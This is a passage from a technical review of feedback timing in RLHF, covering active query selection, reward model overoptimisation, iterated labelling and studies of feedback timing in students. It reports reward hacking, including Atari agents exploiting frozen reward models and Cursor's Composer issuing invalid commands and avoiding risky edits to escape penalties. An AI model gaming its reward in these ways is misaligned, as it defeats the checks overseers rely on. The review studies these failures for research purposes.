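The disputed pair and the close pair have the same average prediction, so a single model that predicted 0.5 for both could not distinguish them. But a label on the disputed pair helps a lot in identifying which model is right. All three models predict that people would split about evenly on the close pair, so one vote for A fits them almost equally well and shows almost nothing about which is right. Using only votes on that pair, it would take about 2,400 labels to distinguish a true preference rate of 52% from an even split.

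A label on the settled pair doesn't change how much to trust each model either. Skipping the label saves effort if the models are right. But if most people would prefer B, the models will keep making the same mistake, because the system won't request a label for that pair.

Uncertainty can also be measured without an ensemble, by checking how well past comparisons cover a new pair. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the difference between two responses as a list of numbers $\psi$, taken from the language model's internal activity. The uncertainty about the pair is proportional to

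$$\sqrt{\psi^{\top}V^{-1}\psi}, \qquad V=\lambda I+\sum_s \psi_s\psi_s^{\top}$$

where the sum runs over all past comparisons, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps $V$ invertible. To see how this works, take $\lambda = 1$ and imagine that responses differ only in length and politeness. After 99 comparisons that differ by one unit of length and none that differ in politeness, the uncertainty is 0.1 for another pair that differs by one unit of length, and 1 for a pair that differs by one unit of politeness. Three comparisons on politeness would cut the second figure to 0.5.

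Zhang and colleagues add this uncertainty to the training objective as a bonus. The bonus rewards the policy for continuing to produce the kinds of responses that people have rarely compared, so that a few unlucky early labels don't eliminate them permanently.

### When an answer is worth its price

Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a question, because the answer may cost more than it is worth. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, trace the study of this trade-off to David Krueger and co-authors, who charged a learning agent a cost $c$ each time it observed a reward and tested several rules of thumb for when it should pay. The ideal rule is to ask when

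$$\mathbb{E}[\text{value of the best choice after the answer}]-\text{value of the best choice now} > c$$

For example, a household robot estimates a 70% chance that its owner wants tea and a 30% chance that she wants coffee. The right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Serving tea at once has an expected value of 0.7, and asking first raises this to 1, a gain of 0.3. If interrupting her subtracts 0.1, the robot should ask. Once the robot is 95% sure, asking adds only 0.05, which no longer justifies the interruption.

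The value of an answer also depends on its reliability. If the owner mumbles and the robot hears her correctly only 60% of the time, hearing "coffee" raises the probability that she wants coffee from 30% to only 39%. The robot would serve tea whatever it heard, so it would gain nothing by asking, even though it is unsure.

An answer is worth more if it also applies to later decisions. If the owner's taste is stable and the robot will serve her 20 more drinks, an answer worth 0.05 per drink is worth 1 in total. A learner following this rule therefore asks more at the start, when it knows least and has the most decisions ahead of it. Its questions fade as it learns, without a timetable, and resume if it meets something unfamiliar.

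Few systems calculate this value exactly. Christiano and colleagues ideally wanted to choose queries by the expected value of the information, but used disagreement among reward models as a rough substitute. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) extends the calculation to the format of the question. In its simulations, robots learn to avoid side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way to a goal. The method groups similar situations and asks most about the groups where earlier feedback revealed the most mistakes. It then chooses a format, such as approval, ranking, correction or demonstration, based on how much the robot would learn, how much effort the person would need to make, and how likely the person is to respond. The method needs the effort and response probabilities in advance, and it assumes that every response is accurate.

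Ji and colleagues worked out how many queries a learner needs if it asks only when uncertain. Their theoretical algorithm describes each response by $d$ features and assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of them. It measures uncertainty by coverage, much as in the example of length and politeness, and asks only when the uncertainty exceeds a threshold $\Gamma$. The number of queries is then at most of the order of

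$$\frac{d}{\Gamma^2}=\frac{d^2}{\Delta^2} \qquad \text{with } \Gamma=\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{d}}$$

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Here $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in reward between the best response to any prompt and a worse one. The bound holds because each query reduces the uncertainty about similar pairs. As a result, the squared uncertainties of all the pairs the algorithm asks about can add up to only about $d$. Each of them is at least $\Gamma^2$, which leaves room for about $d/\Gamma^2$ queries.

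With 10 features and a gap $\Delta$ of 0.5, the bound is about 400 queries, and with a gap of 0.1 it is about 10,000. The bound doesn't depend on how long the algorithm runs, so the algorithm eventually stops making queries. This guarantee is attractive if people's preferences stay the same and the best response is always clearly better than the rest. In open-ended writing, where two good answers may be nearly tied, $\Delta$ could be so small that the bound is too large to be useful.

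Ji and colleagues also built a practical version for language models, which asks for a label only when the model is unsure which response is better. Otherwise, it trains the model on its own prediction as if a person had supplied it. On a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons, the method used roughly half the labels and scored 0.35 percentage points higher on a set of standard tests than ordinary direct preference optimisation. The obvious risk is that when the model is confident but wrong, nobody corrects the mistake and the model trains on it.

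The pair with the most uncertainty may not be the most useful one to label. Suppose the learner estimates that the reward gap between responses A and B is between 0.5 and 2.5 for one prompt, and between −0.2 and 0.4 for another. The first range is wider, but A wins throughout it, whereas either response might win for the second prompt. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, therefore ask about pairs whose winner is still in doubt. They proved that an algorithm based on this idea needs close to the fewest possible labels to get every winner right, under conditions that include no exact ties.

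Near-ties matter when the goal is to rank every pair, since the learner has to resolve them eventually. If the goal is a policy that gives good answers, it matters much less which of two almost equal answers ranks higher.

### Experiments on choosing queries

The evidence from simulated robots is mixed. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues compared ways of choosing pairs on a task where a four-legged robot learns to walk, with ten runs of each. Choosing by uncertainty did better than choosing at random, whether they measured uncertainty by the disagreement among several reward models or by how close one model's prediction was to 0.5. Choosing pairs to cover the widest range of behaviour did no better than random.

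In one version of the test, the simulated teacher could rate two behaviors as tied. Uncertainty-based selection produced more ties than the other methods, and so fewer clear preferences, but the robots still learned to walk better. A tie is informative if the reward model had predicted a clear winner or if the models in its ensemble had made different predictions.

Christiano and colleagues had less success with the same idea. In some of their tasks, which included Atari games, choosing pairs by disagreement led to worse performance than choosing them at random. An ensemble of a few models measures uncertainty crudely, and the pairs it picks may not resemble the behaviour the policy most needs to improve.

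*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the broadest comparisons for language models. For each prompt, 30 open-weight models wrote responses, and an ensemble of reward models predicted the quality of each response and how uncertain that prediction was. A selection rule then picked two responses, and a large language model judged them in place of a person. After each batch, the team updated the ensemble and repeated the process. They used the finished datasets to fine-tune a model by direct preference optimisation and, separately, to train a reward model.

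The table shows how much training on each dataset improved the starting model. The fine-tuning score is an average over four benchmarks, on which the starting model averaged 0.506. The reward model score comes from a separate benchmark, where the starting score was 0.290.

| Rule for choosing the pair | Gain from fine-tuning | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain about which is better (InfoMax) | 0.016 | 0.297 |
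| Two responses that both look strong (DTS) | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| One likely best, one likely worst (DRTS) | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Always a large model against a small one (DeltaQwen) | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Choosing pairs purely by uncertainty did worse than random choice for fine-tuning. For training the reward model, it beat random choice by slightly less than the 0.02 that the team treated as a meaningful difference. The rules that did well on both tasks were designed to select pairs with a large gap in quality. With two of these rules, DeltaUCB and DRTS, models fine-tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs outperformed models trained on 60,000 randomly chosen pairs. The claim of matching older methods with a sixth of the data is based on this result. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full original dataset, a smaller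 saving in data.

This is good evidence for choosing pairs carefully, but only weak evidence for asking when the learner is unsure. DeltaQwen gave the largest gain from fine-tuning without using uncertainty estimates or labels. It treated the answer from a model with 32 billion parameters as better than the answer from one with 0.6 billion. Melikidze and colleagues point out that this shortcut worked poorly for reward models and for other fine-tuning algorithms. Still, the result suggests that much of the saving came from showing the policy a clear contrast between good and bad answers.

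The result makes more sense if we separate what the reward model needs to learn from what the policy needs to learn. An overseer's verdict on an excellent answer and a terrible one adds little to what a decent reward model could predict, but the pair can still teach the policy a lot because it contains an example to imitate and one to avoid. Near-ties are also harder for people to judge, though this difficulty did not arise here because a language model supplied the judgements.

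A learning system can also time its queries by the learner's progress rather than its confidence. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, tested a method called SPARQ on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube. SPARQ requests the correct action when performance falls or fails to improve for a set number of steps. It observes a cooling-off period between queries and stops querying when its budget runs out.

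| When the robot asked | Success rate | Share of query budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% |
| Always | 100% | 26.6% |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% |
| When progress stalled (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% |

SPARQ matched constant querying with half as many queries, but so did random querying. The experiment therefore shows that the robot could manage with fewer queries, but not that their timing mattered. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H accept that the task was too simple to show a difference between SPARQ and random querying. They add that SPARQ spread its queries more evenly over training, which they suggest would be less tiring for a person.

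### Learners that are confidently wrong

All the methods based on uncertainty share a weakness, because a learner that is confidently wrong doesn't ask for feedback. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, tested this with AI assistants that keep written notes on each user's preferences. An assistant could ask a question before acting if its notes didn't make clear what the user wanted, and it could be corrected afterwards if it chose wrongly.

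Language models and simple programs played the users, 40 in a set of household tasks and 20 in online shopping. The assistants learned each user's preferences and then took a test without feedback. The preferences then changed, and the assistants went through a second round of learning and took a test based on the new preferences. The table gives the percentage of tasks they got right.

| Feedback available during learning | Household, original preferences | Household, new preferences | Shopping, original preferences | Shopping, new preferences |
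|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, and no notes | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions before acting | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections after acting | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the household tasks, the assistant that could only ask questions did worse after the user's preferences changed than one with no notes. It rarely asked for clarification in the second round, although it was often wrong. Because its notes recorded that the user liked Coke, for instance, it did not ask and kept serving Coke to someone who now preferred Sprite. In shopping, the same kind of assistant improved but remained about 11 points behind the one that received corrections.

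Liang and colleagues also explain the difference mathematically. If preferences change and the assistant sees no ambiguity, an assistant that never receives corrections makes a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to the number of tasks. One that updates after its first mistake makes at most about one mistake per change. Questions deal with the other kind of error, where the assistant knows that it lacks information. If a fraction $\gamma$ of $T$ tasks are ambiguous, the preferences change $K$ times, and the assistant asks $k$ well-chosen questions with $m$ possible answers each, the expected number of mistakes with both kinds of feedback is at most of the order of

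$$K+\gamma T m^{-k}$$

With 1,000 tasks, 20% of them ambiguous, 3 changes, and two questions with four possible answers each, this gives 3 + 200/16, or about 16 mistakes. Without questions, the second term would be 200.

Corrections improved final test scores more than questions did, but the users had to put up with more wrong actions first. Such mistakes are much more serious when the agent deletes a file than when it brings an unwanted drink. The simulated users noticed and corrected every mistake, whereas real users may tolerate an error or, like the shoppers in the RLHS experiment, not recognise it until later.

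Letting the teacher decide when to step in can catch confident mistakes before they do any harm. In 2013, Lisa Torrey and Matthew Taylor studied a trained agent that advised a learning agent under an advice budget, a limit on how many times it could suggest an action. One of their rules saves advice for situations where the choice matters most, measured by

$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the teacher's estimate of the total reward after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. If a game character can go left for 50 points or right for 48, advice is worth little. If going right means losing the game, the teacher should speak up. Another rule also checks what the student intends to do, and spends advice only if the student is about to make a mistake. In tests on Mountain Car and Pac-Man, Torrey and Taylor found that the same amount of advice had different effects depending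 on when the teacher gave it.

A teacher of this kind doesn't depend on the student's confidence, but it has to watch everything the student does. A program can do that easily, but Muraleedharan and Anamika J H note that a person who decides when to intervene has to monitor the robot continuously, which becomes impractical with many robots. Waiting for the learner to ask takes less of the overseer's attention but misses confident mistakes. Watching for those mistakes uses the attention that the budget was meant to save.

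Adding more reward models to an ensemble doesn't fully solve the problem either. Models that learn from the same labels can share a blind spot, as in the settled pair where all three predicted 0.9. The ensemble in *ActiveUltraFeedback* consists of small networks on top of one language model, so anything that model fails to represent is missing from every member.

A simple safeguard is to use some of the available feedback on randomly chosen cases, however confident the learner is. If the learner is confidently wrong in 2% of cases, 100 random checks have an 87% chance of including at least one of those mistakes ($1-0.98^{100}$). Most of the checks will only confirm the learner's prediction, so they look wasteful if the aim is to ask only when the learner is unsure. They also catch only the mistakes the overseer can recognise.

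## The case for feedback throughout training

Random checks catch a reward model's confident mistakes only if the sample includes the kinds of output the model scores wrongly. Those kinds change as the policy improves and produces answers unlike any that people have judged. Some researchers therefore want people to keep labelling the policy's latest outputs until training ends, however many labels they have already given.

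### How a reward model goes out of date

Suppose the starting policy writes answers of 50 to 200 words. Within that range people prefer longer answers, because they leave less out, so the reward model learns to score longer answers higher. Training then makes the answers longer. People would find a 600-word answer padded, but the reward model's training data included no labelled answers of that length, so it scores them higher still. Researchers use the term distribution shift for this mismatch between the outputs a model learned from and the outputs it now has to score. In RLHF the shift is systematic, because training moves the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highest, which includes the outputs it most overrates.

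Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, distinguish this from a milder problem. Even on familiar outputs, a predicted reward is the true quality plus some error, so choosing the highest predictions partly means choosing the luckiest errors. If quality and error are independent and both follow bell curves, the real share of any predicted gain is

$$\frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)}+\text{Var(error)}}$$

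If true quality and the reward model's error have equal variances, a predicted gain of 2 points means an average true gain of 1. This overestimate wastes effort but can't make the policy worse, because a higher prediction still means higher quality on average. When quality falls while predicted reward rises, there must be another cause, and Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to distribution shift.

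Fresh labels can correct a reward model that overvalues length, because an exploit that becomes common enough to do damage also becomes common in the sample that people judge. Once the policy writes mostly 600-word answers, overseers see those answers and mark down the padded ones. The reward model then learns that extra length no longer helps, which removes the incentive to pad.

### Early experiments with frozen feedback

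In 2017, when Christiano and colleagues gathered all the labels at the start of training, the reward model for the game Pong sometimes learned that losing a point is bad but not that scoring one is good. The resulting agent satisfied this partial reward by keeping the ball in play through extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The labels came from a program that applied the game's true score, so human error did not cause the problem. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback has to be "intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically".

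Labels on an untrained agent's behavior are a weak comparison, though, because they cover so little competent play. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, ran a harder test on nine games. They first trained agents in the usual way, with an expert's demonstrations and up to 6,800 labels, 500 before the main training and the rest during it. Then they froze the reward model from each game's most successful run and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

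Although the frozen model had already learned from a whole run's labels, the new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any of the games. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, because it found loopholes that raised its predicted reward while its true score plummeted. Raising a score without doing what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with the frozen model. With continuing feedback, performance still dropped temporarily while predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors.

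A reward model can train one agent well and fail with the next. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) investigated why, using HalfCheetah, a simulated running task. They kept the number of labels fixed and varied how long the first agent trained between label collections. With more training between collections, the first agent performed better, but new agents trained on its frozen reward model performed worse. Clips from the longest training runs overwhelmingly showed good running, so the labels gave the reward model little information about how a new agent gets from bad running to good.

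In a second experiment, an agent earned reward for staying in one of two connected rooms. It mostly stayed there, so few labels concerned the other room. Some reward models gave spuriously high rewards in that other room, and new agents pursued them. Averaging five reward models removed the problem in this small environment. However, McKinney and colleagues did not find that longer gaps between labels made the failures significantly worse in such simple environments, so the HalfCheetah result may not generalize.

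These experiments support continuing feedback during training, but they also show its limits. The corrections address what one agent does during one training run, so a company that reuses last year's reward model to train this year's policy is in much the same position as Ibarz and colleagues with their frozen reward models.

### Where true quality peaks

Overoptimisation occurs when training continues against an imperfect reward model after true quality starts to fall. Measuring it required far more labels than Gao and colleagues could afford to buy from people, so they replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which the team used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked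 the gold score.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a policy has moved from its starting point. It is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. A simple way to move a policy is best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 5.9, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives about 10.

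With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed these two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how fast quality rises at first and $\beta$ how strongly overoptimisation pulls it down. Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n sampling the peak is at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and the policy is back at its starting quality when the divergence is four times as large. For reinforcement learning the peak is at

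$$d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}, \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*)=\beta d^*$$

and the whole gain is gone at about 7.4 times the peak divergence. If $\alpha=0.3$ and $\beta=0.1$ (invented values), quality peaks at a divergence of 55 with a score of 0.74. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.075 moves the peak out to about 400 and doubles the score there. In the experiments, larger reward models had a lower $\beta$ under reinforcement learning while $\alpha$ hardly changed, so modest improvements in a reward model can buy a lot of safe training.

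More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size predicted preferences little better than chance. Larger policies did not overoptimise more than smaller ones. Developers commonly add a penalty to keep a policy close to its starting point, but this only had the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the quality a policy reached at any given distance from its start, though Gao and colleagues warned that this could depend on their settings.

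*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as direct preference optimisation when the gold score is replaced with the proportion of comparisons the model wins, as judged by GPT-4. Developers therefore can't avoid overoptimisation by doing without a separate reward model.

The second extension concerns the number of labels, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified model the gain in true quality is at most

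$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among possible responses, $K$ is the divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the fraction of responses relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit. If $p$ is 0.01, 10,000 comparisons support a divergence of about 5.3, and each doubling adds only about 0.7. A hundred times as many comparisons would raise the highest possible gain by 37%.

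Aouad and colleagues checked the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable quality grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of $M$. For the smallest reward model, this explained 99.2% of the variation and a plain logarithm explained almost as much (99.0%), but linear and square-root growth in $M$ fitted badly. They selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train a policy.

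The safe distance from the starting policy depends on how many labels the reward model has learned from, and adding more labels on that policy's outputs extends it very slowly. The theorem has little bearing on labels collected during training, however, because it assumes that developers choose the pairs without any information about quality and that each response's quality is independent of every other's. Under the second assumption, finding a good answer gives no clue about where to look for a better one, but collecting labels during training relies on such clues.

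### Refreshing the reward model in rounds

Gao and colleagues also worked out what their formula implies for repeated rounds of labelling. Divide a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If every round follows the same curve from its own starting point, the total is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta d\log k$$

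The last term is the benefit of refreshing. The table applies both formulas to the invented values from before, $\alpha=0.3$ and $\beta=0.1$.

| Divergence $d^2$ | True score, one round | True score, four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.70 | 1.39 |
| 55 | 0.74 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 2.08 |
| 225 | 0.44 | 2.52 |
| 400 | 0.01 | 2.78 |
| 625 | −0.55 | 2.92 |

On these assumptions, four rounds give almost four times the benefit of one. That is surely too optimistic, since it requires each new reward model to be as useful as the first and the policy to have as much room to improve in the fourth round as it had at the start. Gao and colleagues said that the formula must fail beyond some number of rounds, and left finding that number to others.

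In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) collected new preference labels in each of four training rounds. Each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled the pairs, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a new policy. After a single round, policies whose divergence exceeded about 200 collapsed and ended up worse than they started. Refreshing the labels prevented that collapse and raised peak performance. But for most versions of the method the gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

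The improvement over four rounds does not seem to come only from having four times as many labels. When the team trained each reward model on only the newest batch, the final policies still did much better than those from the first round, even though the reward models in the first and final rounds had learned from the same number of labels. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked even better, so both the freshness and the number of labels seem to matter.

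Wolf and colleagues got their best results by restarting the policy from its original state in every round. This probably explains why pooling helped them, even though Christiano and colleagues chose to discard their oldest Atari labels. A restarted policy has to pass through its early behaviour again, where old labels are still useful, while Christiano and colleagues' agents never went back. Restarting mattered because overoptimised policies were hard to rescue. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy instead, a policy that had gone wrong twice did not recover, even with a better reward model.

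These models were small, with 410 million parameters in the policy and mostly 70 million in the reward model, and no people judged the outputs. A theoretical analysis, *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), also supports feedback throughout training, since labeling outputs closer to the current policy's reduces one term in its error bound. It doesn't specify how to divide a given number of labels between rounds.

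### Efficient Exploration at Scale

The largest of these comparisons of label schedules comes from Google DeepMind. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained Gemma, a language model with 9 billion parameters, on up to 200,000 prompts covering writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects. For each prompt the model wrote two or more responses, and a simulated judge chose between two of them. The prompts came in batches of 64. The team compared four methods:

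| Method | When the policy changes | Which responses the judge compares |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | After all the choices are in | Two from the starting policy |
| Periodic | After every 400 batches | Two from the latest policy |
| Online | After every batch | Two picked at random from 16 by the current policy |
| Information-directed | After every batch | The two of 16 whose comparison the reward model is least sure about |

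In the periodic method, each round lasts 400 batches, or 25,600 choices, so 200,000 choices make just under eight rounds. At the end of each round, the method trains a new reward model on all choices so far and restarts the policy from its original state, the design that worked best for Wolf and colleagues. The online method keeps one reward model and one policy and adjusts both slightly after each batch. The information-directed method adds an ensemble of 100 small networks to the reward model and uses their disagreement to pick the pair for comparison.

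Earlier online methods had a serious flaw, in that the policy improved for a while and then collapsed. Developers could go back to a version from before the collapse, or delay it by training more slowly, but in the team's tests both remedies cost performance. The cure that worked was a small change to the training signal. When the reward model gives response $Y$ a probability $p$ of beating response $Y'$, the policy becomes more or less likely to write $Y$ in proportion to

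$$p-\tfrac{1}{2}+\epsilon$$

Without the last term, a pair with $p=0.7$ pushes the better response up by 0.2 and the worse one down by 0.2. Asghari and colleagues added a small positive number $\epsilon$, which they call an affirmative nudge. With $\epsilon=0.05$, the pushes would be 0.25 up and 0.15 down. The nudge prevented the collapse without slower training. A plausible reason is that pushing a response down doesn't determine what the policy will write instead, so a long series of equal pushes in both directions can leave it writing nonsense.

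Each policy's score was the share of 1,000 new prompts on which the judge preferred its response to the starting model's. All three methods with fresh choices did much better than the offline one. The information-directed method did best, and with fewer than 20,000 choices it matched what the offline method achieved with 200,000. This measured saving of more than tenfold came from the combination of fresh outputs, continual updates, the nudge and the choice of informative pairs, so only part of it is due to the schedule.

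The paper's best-known number, a thousandfold saving, is a projection. The team fitted a curve to each method's results and extended both until one million choices for the new method matched one billion for the offline method, which is 5,000 times the largest number of choices in the experiment. Going from 20,000 to one million multiplies the new method's choices by 50. In the projection, the offline method then needs 5,000 times as many choices, which is roughly 50 raised to the power 2.2. Small errors in the fitted curves have a large effect on the estimated saving, which would be about 230-fold if the true exponent were 1.8.

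A reward model simulated all the feedback. Google had trained it on real human choices, starting from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model than Gemma. Its choices were drawn at random according to its predicted probabilities, so they were inconsistent in the way the Bradley–Terry formula describes, but they weren't affected by fatigue or shifting standards. The reward model also supplied the final scores, so if the policy had learned to exploit one of its quirks, the scores would have risen as if the policy had improved. Human judges may also have weaknesses that a policy could exploit.

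### What frequent refreshing costs

Periodic retraining takes much more work as the rounds get shorter, because each round starts training again on all the labels so far. With $r$ equal rounds, the work adds up to $1+2+\dots+r$ rounds' worth of labels, which is $(r+1)/2$ times the work of training once at the end. Eight rounds take 4.5 times the work. Retraining after every 64 of 200,000 choices would take 3,125 rounds and more than 1,500 times the work. Asghari and colleagues found that shorter periods gave better results but became "computationally onerous", so their online method adjusts the existing models instead.

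Continual adjustment also has drawbacks. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes training on a policy's own fresh outputs as expensive and often harder to stabilise than offline training, since every cycle needs new outputs and evaluations. Labellers also have to be available each time the team needs new answers. A team with a fixed set of pairs can send them all out at once to as many labellers as it can hire, but one that updates after every 64 choices has to collect each batch of answers before it can generate the next pairs. Collecting 20,000 choices this way would take more than 300 batches.

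Some researchers try to keep the reward model up to date without asking people for more feedback. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) introduces R2M, which feeds the policy's changing internal activity into the reward model and adds little computation. In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), the reward model sorts the policy's new responses into good and bad, drops the ambiguous ones, and trains on the rest. Both methods could help a reward model apply what it has already learned to unfamiliar text. But if people have started to find the policy's answers padded, the reward model can't learn that from its own scores.

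### How often companies collect new feedback

The fastest cycle any company has described is at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a new version of its coding model, Composer, as often as every five hours. The company infers rewards from how users respond to the model's work, rather than asking anyone for labels. It then updates the model, tests it for regressions, and redeploys it. In one comparison with live users, the updated model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

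Speed matters here because the training method estimates how a small change to the policy would affect its average reward, and the estimate is valid only for outputs from the policy being changed. The method therefore needs new outputs after each update. Cursor says it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of Tab, its model for suggesting edits, and collect the data for the next step. However, feedback from ordinary use is noisy, so each update to Composer needs a very large batch.

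Even at this pace, Composer learned to exploit its reward. Cursor originally discarded examples containing an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it the penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Fresh data did not remove either incentive, because the same faulty reward rule scored it. Engineers had to count invalid commands as failures and rewrite part of the reward. Ibarz and colleagues' finding that hacking persists only under frozen feedback therefore depends on a judge who recognises the exploit and marks it down.

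Meta works on a slower cycle and uses paid judges. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for chatting in character on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, built between January 2024 and September 2025, about one every six weeks. In each cycle, annotators ranked responses to recent conversations, and the team trained new reward models before updating the chat model. The team kept each update small to avoid overfitting to reward models that are accurate only near the current policy. In week-long tests against a baseline, seven of the eight publicly released versions increased how much people used the product. Engagement isn't the same as quality, and the team also changed its data and its questions to annotators during this period, so these results don't isolate the benefit of fresh labels.

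According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), both Anthropic in 2022 and Meta's Llama 2 project in 2023 had crowdworkers judge their newest models, typically every week. Llama 2 started with 1.5 million public comparisons and kept them in its data throughout. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) notes that outsiders can't fully examine the data and training details behind either project.

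*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) compares Anthropic's refreshed model with an earlier one. The refreshed model did better, but it had also learned from about 20% more data and used improved training settings. RLHF makes a policy's answers less varied, so labels on the newest policy alone would cover an ever narrower range of answers. Anthropic therefore had crowdworkers talk to several older and newer versions at once.

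## Does the timing of feedback matter in itself, and for the same reasons in people and models?

There is experimental evidence for both immediate and delayed feedback. Students finished the LISP tutor's exercises fastest with immediate correction, while engineering students did better in exams when they saw solutions a week late. Neither result shows that timing matters in itself, because changing the timing usually changes something else, such as how long students stay stuck or when they return to the material. Reviews that pool many studies, and experiments that cover many classes, are better evidence of whether timing has a general effect.

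### Pooled evidence from students

Kulik and Kulik (1988) combined 53 studies of feedback timing in verbal learning and found that the results depended on the setting. Immediate feedback usually worked better in classrooms with real quizzes and materials, while delayed feedback usually worked better in experiments on how people learn the content of a test. Laboratory studies of list learning favored immediate feedback in some cases and delayed feedback in others. Smith and Kimball (2010), in *Learning from Feedback*, describe the advantage of delay as fairly robust in controlled experiments with multiple-choice tests, where the delays ranged from 15 seconds to four days.

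Some of the evidence for immediate feedback is flawed. Butler, Karpicke and Roediger (2007) point out that in many studies, one group used a device that let students keep choosing until they found the right answer, while the other group got ordinary feedback later. The first group got extra attempts as well as earlier corrections, so its advantage may have had nothing to do with timing.

Evidence for delay has a different flaw. Suppose two students do the same homework on day 0 and take a test on day 14. If one gets feedback on day 0 and the other on day 7, the first has 14 days to forget it and the second has only 7. Moving the second student's test to day 21 would fix that, but she would then take it a week longer after the homework. Changing the delay therefore always changes the time from feedback to test, the time from homework to test, or both. *Immediate Versus Delayed Feedback on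 Learning* (Lu, Sales and Heffernan, 2021) tried to remove the flaw by keeping the time from feedback to test constant for students learning a second language. Immediate feedback then led to significantly better results for conceptual knowledge, while timing made no difference for situational knowledge.

*ManyClasses 1* (2021) tested timing in a much wider range of courses. According to Campus Technology's *Indiana U Researchers Create New Model for Studying Student Learning at Scale* (2021), the experiment covered 2,081 students in 38 courses, with instructors from 17 disciplines and 15 campuses. Teachers used their own assignments, and students got feedback either as soon as they submitted their work or a few days later. The overall effect on later class assessments was 0.002, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05. None of the 40 class and student characteristics that the team had chosen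 in advance clearly changed the effect.

This result rules out a large average benefit from either immediate or delayed feedback across courses like these, including a benefit for delay close to the size that Mullet and colleagues found. Timing could still matter in particular kinds of class, and the team saw hints of a modest advantage for delay in some kinds that were rare in the sample. The experiment did not test feedback in the middle of a problem, since even the students who received immediate feedback had already finished the assignment.

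The study also could not easily have detected dependence on feedback. Benjamin Motz, one of the project's leaders, explained in a podcast interview with Campus Technology (2021) that each student received both timings at different points in the course. If prompt feedback had made students less inclined to check their own work, they would have carried that habit into the assignments with delayed feedback, and the comparison would not have shown the effect.

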